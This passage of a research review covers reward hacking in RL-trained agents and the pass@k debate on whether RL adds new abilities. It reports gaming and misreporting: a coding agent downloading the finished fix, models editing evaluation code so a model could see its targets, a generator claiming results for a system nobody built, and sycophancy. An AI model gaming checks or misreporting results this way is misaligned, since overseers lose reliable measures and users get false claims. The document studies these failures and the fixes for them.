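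Some discoveries would still be out of reach with MONA. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly. But winning at Go is a clear goal, so AlphaGo didn't need MONA. The method is most useful for goals like profit, where an overseer can't tell whether a surprising plan that scores well is brilliant or fraudulent.

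The size of each step also affects what an agent can learn under MONA, because MONA allows a step's measured result to serve as its reward. If a materials agent proposes one alloy at a time, and a laboratory tests each before the next proposal, the agent can still learn from alloys whose performance nobody predicted. The ceiling applies to plans in which early steps help later for reasons the overseer doesn't foresee. Because MONA constrains only multi-step plans, it doesn't prevent cheating that takes one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that just returns the expected test answers.

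Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought that developers could still catch most cheating by monitoring, and that giving up performance wasn't yet worthwhile.

### Fixing the reward and its surroundings

Most developers instead wait for an agent to cheat and then close the loophole, as Cursor did with Composer. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a coding agent that was supposed to repair software but looked up the finished repair. It searched the project's history and downloaded the source code from GitHub and through Python's package installer and networking tools. The developers then hid the project's history and blocked most network access. Closing such loopholes has little downside, since an agent that can't copy the answer has to work it out.

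Closing a loophole that works on every problem can help far more than closing many that each work on only one. *Wrong the Same Way* tested this with a small model whose checker accepted two kinds of wrong answer, one that was the same for every problem and one that differed for each. Removing the shared wrong answer left the model with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the same number of checker errors from the scattered kind left it with 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching it couldn't have told which repair had worked. The same may be true of agents, since an agent would get far more practice at a lie that works on every customer than at one that works on a single customer. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a full-sized model.

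Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) argue in *SimHack* against relying on repairs, because training environments are becoming too complex to secure and penalising detected cheating can teach a model to avoid detection. Their simulator instead learns from a few smaller training runs to predict when cheating will take over in a planned one. Its estimates of when cheating typically starts were off by 11.3%. A developer can use these estimates to choose a safer training plan, but they cover only detectable cheating.

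### Held-out measures and early stopping

A developer can keep at least one measure out of the reward and use it to check the others. For an agent trained on sales, the developer could track refunds and repeat customers. Training never rewards the agent for these, so a rise in sales without a rise in repeat customers is a warning. A held-out measure loses some of its independence if the developer uses it to choose among versions of the agent, but picking the best of 20 versions distorts it far less than training on it with millions of examples would. Held-out measures can also miss faults they don't test for. OpenAI's sycophantic update passed its offline evaluations because none of them tested for sycophancy.

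Held-out measures can also show when to stop. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then trained a language model against the small ones and scored it with the large one. The large model's score rose and then fell, following

true score = d × (a − b × log d)

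where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. By this formula, the true score peaks at 37% of the distance at which all the gain has disappeared. Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. At a given distance from the starting model, it didn't measurably improve the true score, though they caution that this may depend on their settings.

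*EvalStop* (2026) automatically ends an RLHF run after its evaluation score drops several times in a row, and keeps the best version so far. On a shared computing cluster where 80% of the runs were RLHF, it caught 99% of those that were reward hacking, and 98% of the runs it stopped were in fact reward hacking. A rule that stopped every run at a fixed point wrongly ended 65% of the healthy ones.

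Early stopping takes little effort, and Meta relied on it when training its ad-writing model on clicks. But it also ends the search for better ads, and it only works if the distortion is detected in time. If an agent updates daily on sales and customers have 30 days to return a product, the agent will have updated about 30 times before the shop knows how many of the first day's sales were returned.

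## Rewarding research ideas by citations and by experimental results

Sales and clicks are poor measures of whether an agent has discovered anything new. Developers can reward new knowledge more directly by counting how often scientists cite work like the agent's, or by running the experiments it proposes and scoring the results. In 2026, several groups each used one of these rewards to train language models that propose research ideas.

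### A judge trained on citations

Citations arrive too slowly to score each new idea, so citation-based systems learn from old papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call their version reinforcement learning from community feedback. They took 2.1 million papers from the preprint server arXiv and formed 720,341 pairs. The two papers in a pair came from the same narrow field and about the same date, but one had at least eight more citations than the other, and the difference was at least 30% of the higher count. Physics papers made up 83% of the pairs.

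The team then used GRPO to train a judge. It read both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned in writing, and earned a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper. In a test on 1,000 new pairs, an answer counted only if the judge picked the right paper regardless of which was shown first. The best judge, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without special training. The gap is only 11 pairs, so training brought a fairly small open model about level with a leading one.

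The judge was equally accurate (83.1%) on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Training also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers had the same author or covered very similar topics, so the judge had learned more than which authors and topics are popular.

In the last step, a second model read a paper's title and abstract and proposed several follow-up ideas. The judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was the share of its contests that it won. With four ideas that the judge ranks consistently, GRPO gives these advantages:

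| Idea | Contests won | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

The average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are. Training therefore reinforces the best of four poor ideas as much as the best of four brilliant ones, and developers can't tell from the reward whether the ideas are improving.

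Tong and colleagues gave 200 papers to the trained generator and to its untrained version. Three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on which idea had more potential impact. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the comparisons, and a 4-billion-parameter one won 76.5%. When the team retrained the larger model using a judge that had not been trained on citations, it still won 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on an ordinary language model's preferences, and the citation data added 8.5 points. Against ideas from the three voting models themselves, the generator beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but won only 43.0% of comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro.

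### Five levels of impact

*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) objects that recording only which paper won discards the margin. It also points out that the paired papers had different research goals. A judge could therefore pick winners by the topic's popularity or the way an abstract describes its results, without learning which ideas suit a given goal.

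They sorted about 100,000 computer science papers into five levels by citations per year, from about 0.3 or fewer at the bottom to 40 or more at the top. A language model extracted each paper's research goal and idea, with instructions to leave out the results. Their reward model learned to predict the level from the goal and idea. It predicted the exact level 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for random guessing, and was within one level 90.6% of the time.

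With this reward, they trained an 8-billion-parameter generator and had three GPT models judge whether each of its ideas was impactful compared with a published idea for the same goal. By majority vote, the share of ideas judged impactful rose from 30.66% for the original model to 51.66%. Imitating published ideas without the reward had lowered it to 26.61%. The share depends heavily on the evaluator. GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of the trained model's ideas impactful, while GPT-5.1 rated only 19.9% impactful, up from 3.45% before training. All three evaluators still ranked the trained model first.

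This only partly answers their own criticism. Each goal in their data comes from one paper and is paired with one idea, so the reward model was never trained on two approaches to the same goal with different citation counts. It may have learned mostly which goals are popular. During the generator's training, the four ideas in a group share a goal, so the goal's popularity can't explain differences in their rewards. Those differences could reflect a better method or simply a style of writing that often goes with well-cited papers.

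One sample idea shows how style could affect an idea's rating. When asked about detecting fake faces with several kinds of camera, the trained generator described a new system in detail and claimed that the system, which nobody had built, achieved state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks. The analysis attributes the idea's high rating to its technical detail and doesn't mention the invented results.

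Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *TIGER*, which trains a generator on one researcher's ratings of earlier ideas. A separate model rewrites each new idea in neutral language before it is scored, and a quality judge subtracts points if the idea presents expected results as established facts or repackages existing work. Without the quality judge, the generator's ideas lost 69 of 76 comparisons with the full system's, though the evaluator was again a language model.

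### Language models as evaluators

Neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues carried out any of the generated ideas, so no idea could succeed, fail or attract a citation. A model that predicts citations supplied the reward, and other language models assessed the result. If all these models give high scores to the same kind of confident, detailed proposal, a generator can improve its score without producing better ideas. Both teams acknowledge this weakness.

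Language models and human experts seem to disagree about ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that language models consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, but experts' ratings contradicted theirs. Many of the questions were narrow or stayed close to the paper that had prompted them. In the data of Gu and colleagues, a reward model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings correctly predicted one PhD researcher's preferences in only 45.8% of pairs, less than the 50% expected by chance. A reward model trained on another PhD researcher's ratings was correct in 74.6%.

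Research ideas can be checked against outside evidence by comparing them with papers published later. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had a Llama model propose 200 ideas, half after reading papers from before June 2023 and half from only the name of a topic. Each idea's score came from the citations and publication venue of the best similar paper from the next 30 months, or was 0 if no paper was similar enough. Ideas based on earlier papers averaged 0.297 and the others 0.119, although a language model rated the two sets almost equally. Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those the language model considered more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). For the other half, the correlation was weaker and could be due to chance.

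The test is flawed because the Llama model's training data ran until December 2023 and may have included some of the papers the model seemed to anticipate. One of its best matches was IP-Adapter, an image-generation method published in August 2023. Jiang also concedes that the score favours conformity. An idea does well only if somebody else had a similar one soon afterwards, so the most original ideas would score 0.

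### What citations track

Researchers often cite a paper because it was useful, but they also cite papers that are convenient reviews, sources of standard datasets, or well-known mistakes. Kale and colleagues removed about 32,000 reviews and surveys from their data because these mainly summarise other people's ideas. They also note that citations depend on a field's habits, an author's visibility and the advantages of being at a well-known institution.

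Researchers can deliberately raise their citation counts. Some cite themselves heavily or agree to cite one another, and some reviewers ask for references to their own work. An agent that published its own papers could do this on a much larger scale. If it wrote 50 papers and each cited all the earlier ones, it would create 1,225 citations even if no one else read them. The generators described here can't do that, because their reward comes from a reward model's prediction, so they can only exploit that model's mistakes.

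Even when researchers cite honestly, a paper's importance can take a long time to show in its citations. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan examined research articles published in 2001 and measured novelty by whether a paper's references combined journals in ways no earlier paper had. Social Science Space reports that highly novel papers had 40% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the 1% most cited in their field and year. Their citation counts also varied 15% more, which made them riskier. According to VoxEU, the advantage appeared only from the fourth year after publication, and for moderately novel papers it took at least nine years. LSE Blogs' *Bias against novelty in science* adds that highly novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's recent articles are cited.

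Delays like these can change a paper's training label. Suppose a paper gets 2 citations a year for three years, then 30 a year for the next seven. Kale and colleagues' method would place it in the second-lowest of five levels after three years, but in the second-highest after ten, when its average would be 21.6 citations a year. Tong and colleagues' test on papers from 2025 used citation counts from July 2026, at most 19 months after publication. Its 83.1% accuracy is therefore evidence about early popularity, before the advantage of novel work usually appears.

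Some papers take much longer to be recognized. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) argues that these "sleeping beauties" can matter even if they are rare. People who defend existing ideas may resist new findings, and researchers in other fields may recognize them first. Patents could provide an earlier signal in some areas. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) found that, among biomedical papers cited by patents, novel ones got their first patent citation sooner than others. The novel papers covered less popular topics, which the study suggests left them with less competition for attention. A developer could add patent citations to the reward, though many important discoveries never lead to a patent.

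### An idea that breaks with its field

A reward model trained on past citations can only reward qualities that attracted citations in the past. Before 2012, for example, most computer vision researchers designed by hand the features that their programs detected in images. A reward model trained on citations up to 2011 would probably have scored a proposal for better handmade features higher than one for a large neural network that learned directly from pixels. Such networks soon became the dominant approach.

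Counting citations over a longer period wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because picking the winner of each pair discourages risk. Suppose a conventional proposal always gets 20 citations, while a radical one gets 5 citations 95% of the time and 2,000 the other 5%. The radical proposal averages about 105 citations, five times as many as the conventional one, but loses 95% of their comparisons. A judge rewarded for naming the winner therefore learns to choose the conventional proposal, and a generator rewarded by that judge learns to avoid radical ones.

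Tong and colleagues define potential impact as a paper's expected total citations, which would favour the radical proposal here. But their training teaches the judge to predict which paper is more likely to get more citations. Kale and colleagues' five levels have a similar effect, because 2,000 citations a year fall in the same level as 40 and the reward depends on a single predicted level. A developer could reduce this bias against radical proposals by training a model to predict the whole range of possible citation counts and basing the reward on the average or the upper end. The model would still have little evidence for its prediction if the idea resembled nothing in its training data.

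### Carrying out the ideas

Instead of waiting for citations, researchers can try an idea and see whether it works. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers in natural language processing and randomly gave each an idea from either a human expert or an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Experts had also scored the ideas out of 10 before anyone tried them:

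| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas started with a clear lead, but their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. They ended up slightly behind, though with only 43 projects that final difference could be due to chance. The model is old, and newer models may propose ideas whose scores fall less.

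These results support Silver and Sutton's warning about prejudgement, although here the experts overrated attractive ideas instead of rejecting strange ones. An agent trained on the experts' first impressions would have learned to write more proposals that look good but turn out worse than expected.

### Experimental results as a reward

Experiments in AI research can run automatically, so their results can serve as a reward. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose research ideas and another turn them into code, which ran on GPUs. The two tasks were to train a small language model well in 25 minutes and to improve on standard GRPO when training a model to solve mathematics problems.

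They used these results to train a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO. On the mathematics task, the average accuracy achieved by its ideas rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, counting ideas that failed to run as 0. The best idea in each round didn't get better over the rounds on either task. On the language-modelling task, the model increasingly repeated two simple ideas: replacing one standard normalisation layer with another, and averaging several saved versions of the weights. These made up 51 of its 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end.

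The size of the rewards helps explain why. On this task, an idea received a reward of 1 divided by the trained model's loss (its prediction error), or 0 if the code failed. An idea that only matched the starting recipe, with a loss of 3.255, received 0.307. The best idea from a separate search had a loss of 3.141 and would have received 0.318. It would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to match the average reward of a safe idea that always ran. Training on this reward led the model to avoid ambitious work, even though the reward was measured in real experiments. Ideas that followed longer reasoning failed more often, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training.

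Si and colleagues did better with a search that left the weights unchanged. They ran batches of ideas, showed the model the results and asked it for improved or completely different ideas. On the mathematics task, the best recipe reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the starting recipe and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford class with the same assignment. On the other task, the best recipe cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. The search used Claude models and GPT-5, which are stronger than the model trained with GRPO, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the method.

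Running the experiment doesn't prevent cheating either. During development, models several times changed the code so that the small language model could see the tokens it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to rewrite the evaluation to stop this. An idea that works in a small, short run may also fail in a larger one, and they didn't test whether this happens.

### Predicting experiments instead of running them

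Experiments with larger models soon become too expensive to run for every idea. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical reinforcement learning run would need results for 25,600 proposals. Testing each proposal would take 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip, so the run would cost more than $16 million.

A model can learn to predict some of these results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of methods collected from public leaderboards. After supervised fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter model picked the method with the better benchmark score in 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Benchmark scores are a closer proxy than citations for whether an idea works. But leaderboards contain only methods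 that somebody thought worth reporting, while a model that generates ideas also produces many that don't work at all.

Lin and colleagues therefore combined predictions with a small number of real experiments. They gave GPT-6 Sol the results of 100 real training runs and asked it to predict how much each new proposal would improve a language model. These predictions were the reward for training Qwen3.8-27B. Three times during training, the team ran some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the data GPT-6 Sol used. The whole process used 200 real runs.

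They then tested proposals from several models in real training runs on new tasks. The gains below are for language models that write one token after another, in thousandths of a bit per byte of text:

| Source of proposals | Average gain | Best of four proposals | Proposals that made things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70% |
| The same model, shown 300 real results | 4.0 | 16.5 | 41% |
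| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 real results | 6.2 | 11.3 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39% |

Unlike in Si and colleagues' experiment, training improved the best proposals as well as the average. Lin and colleagues gave a bonus to less common kinds of proposal and ranked repeats below every valid new one, which may have kept the model from settling on a few safe ideas. They also used a newer model and a different reward, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. The proposals improved on a reference recipe for each task but didn't necessarily beat the best known recipe, so they may not count as discoveries by the record-breaking definition.

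The real runs during training were essential. In a version that kept only the original 100 results, GPT-6 Sol at first correctly predicted which of two proposals would do better 72% of the time. By step 128, this had fallen to 37%, worse than chance, because the trained model had moved towards proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that a change to the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) would improve a family of small models called NanoChat, but it made them worse. Without new results, that change's share of the NanoChat proposals grew from 30% to 79%. With new results, a real run showed that the change was harmful, and its share fell to 8%.

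A judge trained on citations could go wrong in the same way and would be much harder to correct. Lin and colleagues could check a proposal with a training run that took hours or days. Checking the ideas that a citation judge scored highest would mean carrying them out, publishing the results and waiting several years for citations.

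## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

When Si and colleagues trained a model on experimental results, its average research idea improved but its best ideas didn't. Sceptics think this result is typical, because the base model can already produce the right answers occasionally and reinforcement learning only makes it produce them more often. If they're right, an agent trained on outcomes will become more reliable but will seldom find anything the base model couldn't.

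Researchers have mostly tested this on mathematics, programming and puzzles, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). People already know the answers to these problems, so the tests can show that an answer is new to the model but not that it is new to the world.

### One attempt or 256

The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

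pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 1% of its attempts and problem B in 0.5%. After training, it solves A in 60% of its attempts and never solves B.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 30% |
| 16 | 15% | 8% | 11% | 50% |
| 96 | 62% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 92% | 72% | 82% | 50% |

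The trained model succeeds 40 times as often as the base model on a single attempt. The two are level at about 96 attempts, and the base model is far ahead by 256, because extra attempts can't help the trained model with B.

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k answers contains at least one of them:

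pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct answer, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64 ÷ 120, or 53%.

### The base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) set off the debate by giving base models many more attempts than usual. It compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO. On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Programming problems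 and problems with diagrams showed the same pattern.

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model and followed its progress on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on:

| GRPO steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In a comparison of six algorithms on the same problems, three avoided the decline and scored above the base model at 256 attempts, though by no more than 0.6 points.

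Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those. For two AIME problems, the researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these were much like the solutions the base model tended to write itself.

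A model that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, on the other hand, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning can't. But DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show whether the new reasoning came from that training or from R1's much larger base model.

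The paper suggests that better exploration, more training, or agents that interact with an environment over many turns might overcome the limit, and it cites Silver and Sutton's essay for the last of these. Its experiments used single answers that were checked immediately, so they provide little evidence about an agent that can try something, see what happens and adjust.

### Longer training

Researchers at Nvidia soon tried longer training, which they called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and used a version of GRPO with a KL penalty, periodically resetting the reference model to keep the model exploring. They concluded that such training can expand what a model is able to solve, especially where the starting model was weak.

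Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, then gave ProRL's models and their starting model up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four of the team had also worked on ProRL. Some of the puzzles came out like this:

| Puzzle | One attempt, before → after training | Most attempts tried | Success by then, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice problems | 0% → 18% | 8,192 | 100% → 100% |
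| Colouring a hard graph | 12% → 96% | 2,048 | 100% → 100% |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% → 88% | 4,096 | 90% → 100% |
| Boxnet (planning how to move boxes) | 2% → 10% | 16,384 | 35% → 49% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% → 28% | 1,024 | 40% → 30% |

Across 3,404 questions, ProRL's second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Thirty-nine of the 48 were outside mathematics, which fits the Nvidia team's claim about weak areas. Every other trained model in the study also lost more questions than it gained, some by only a few.

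It is hard to say whether training added the ability to colour graphs with 20 points. The starting model coloured only 2% of these graphs correctly within eight attempts, so anyone using the two models would say that it had. But the starting model coloured 90% correctly within 4,096 attempts, which works out to about one success in 1,800 attempts if the graphs were all equally hard.

### When every attempt fails

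Part of the explanation is that under GRPO, a group of answers that all fail teaches the model nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure, which it must if the model is to learn from it:

chance of a useful group = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

The model learns from a group of attempts at a problem only if some succeed and others fail. In a group of eight, the chance of this is 99% if the model solves the problem half the time and 8% if it solves it 1% of the time. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, training would need about 125,000 groups to get one useful example. The model therefore learns little from the problems that would most extend its abilities.

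This explains why a model doesn't learn to solve new problems, but not why it stops solving some that it could solve before. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the model gives the correct answer less often than a wrong one. A group of attempts with no success doesn't change the model, so much of the harm presumably comes from training on other problems, which changes the same weights. If a familiar method keeps earning reward on those problems, the model will also use it more often on a problem that needs an unusual method.

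*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified case in which a very small model has to find a path through a network. It proves that basic reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, amounts to supervised training on the model's own correct paths. Reinforcement learning can still beat supervised training on the original examples, because the model's attempts include correct paths that weren't in those examples. But the model's answers kept getting less varied even after it got every training problem right.

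### Gains that the average hides

A fall in pass@256 doesn't prove that training added nothing, since losses on some problems can outweigh gains on others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that ordinary training is bound to lower pass@256. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can't raise that estimate, but it can still make the model's answers less varied.

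In their main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model went through its training problems 20 times. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, its single-attempt success rate on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number that the base model had solved.

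Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A failure in their setup earns −1, and if training doesn't subtract the group's average, eight failures make those eight answers less likely and leave more probability for others. The argument that a model learns nothing when every attempt fails therefore applies to GRPO, which subtracts the average, but not to all reinforcement learning. Making wrong answers less likely is still a slow way to find a rare solution.

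### Combining skills

A model might also learn to solve a hard problem by learning its parts on easier ones. In 2025 Yuan and colleagues reported that once a model had two simple skills, f and g, it could learn to combine them as f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning.

*Composition-RL* (2026) applies this idea to mathematics by joining two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after training on these pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the chains in hundreds of attempts.

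*Select and Improve* (2026) found that the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on the model's earlier training. The model first learned short algebraic calculations from worked examples. When these included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved its performance on chains of three to five parts. Without them, reinforcement learning brought no improvement on the chains, although the model could do each part. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, and nobody has fully explained why.

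*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar limit. Reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills, often to above 69% accuracy, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. When a problem required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. These results suggest that reinforcement learning is better at extending an existing ability to combine skills than at creating that ability.

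### A little help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to supply the missing first successes. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find the problems at the edge of its ability. They fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model, then trained it with GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They repeated this cycle three times.

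Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. In total, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems the base models had left unsolved, but failed 38 that the base models had solved.

The study is good evidence that a small amount of help can make further training more productive, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities by itself. Sceptics already accept that a model can learn new reasoning from a teacher, and the study does not compare its results with those of a model that received only the teacher's solutions.

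The starting scores are also surprisingly low. One 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a DeepSeek model less than a fifth of that size averaged 31% per attempt on the same competition. If a length limit cut off the larger model's answers, for example, some of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

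### A few different decisions

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, built a hybrid of a trained model and its base model to find where the two differ. If both models had the same top choice for the next token given the text so far, the hybrid sampled from the base model as usual. Otherwise, it used the trained model's choice. The base model generated about 96% of the tokens.

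On 120 AIME problems, the hybrid recovered about nine-tenths of the gain from training:

| Model (4 billion parameters) | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way recovered 35% of the improvement. The trained model's later decisions mattered more and were harder to imitate. In one solution, it wrote "Wait" after an addition and checked whether it had counted anything twice. These pauses had to come at the right places, and when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" according to a fixed rule, its accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%.

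Sceptics can argue from this result that the base model already had most of the necessary knowledge, because it wrote nearly everything. Their opponents can reply that it lacked the judgement to use that knowledge, and that this judgement is an ability. The hybrid also beat the trained model at 256 attempts, which suggests that the useful decisions learned in training can be kept without the loss of variety that training causes. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval, −0.3 to 10.7 points, includes zero.

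Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may improve a model's ability to detect errors in its reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports evidence against this from arithmetic, where training changed what the model wrote but not how it represented reasoning errors internally. The model may instead have learned to act on an error signal it already had.

### How far to trust pass@k

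Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's starting model solved 28 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts, compared with 25 for a ProRL model. But a correct final answer somewhere in thousands of attempts is poor evidence of sound reasoning, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Models don't guess evenly among those numbers, but a program that did would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right within 256 attempts, and would almost always get it right within 8,192.

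Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems to check whether the base model had reached its correct answers by luck. On a set of school mathematics problems, it had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and on AIME for 5 of the 6 they could judge. Their judgments were sometimes generous, though. One of the two base-model solutions they printed reaches the correct answer, 73, only because two mistakes cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 instead of 905. The method was right, so the answer wasn't a pure guess, but the solution was still incorrect. Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass every unit test by luck, and the base models also caught up with the models trained by reinforcement learning there.

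A trained model may also answer correctly without reasoning better. Yu and colleagues found that on some puzzles, the written reasoning had little effect on the answer. On those puzzles, training a model to answer directly improved its accuracy about as much as training it to reason in writing first.

These studies also used small models, mostly with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues' longest reported GRPO run lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Leading companies rarely release the base models behind their products, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them. With larger models, the test questions can also be too easy. Wu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter starting models already solved nearly all the mathematics questions when given thousands of attempts, which left training almost nothing to add.

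### Whether a one-in-a-billion answer counts

A language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, so in principle a base model can produce any text, including the proof of every provable theorem. Saying that it could already produce an answer is therefore meaningful only with a stated number of attempts. Wu and colleagues calculate that even 8,192 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700, so the rate could still be 1 in 3,000 or 1 in a billion.

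Training can turn a very rare solution into a common one without adding anything new at any single step. Suppose a solution depends on nine decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in a billion attempts, so training directly on this problem would be hopeless. But on a problem that needs only two of the decisions, the model will succeed 1% of the time, which is often enough to earn some rewards. If training on such problems raises the success rate for each decision to 80%, and the KL penalty is weak enough to allow it, the success rate on the original problem becomes 0.8⁹, or about 13%. In practice nobody could have got this solution from the base model, so it seems reasonable to call it a new ability. How often training works this way remains uncertain after the composition experiments.

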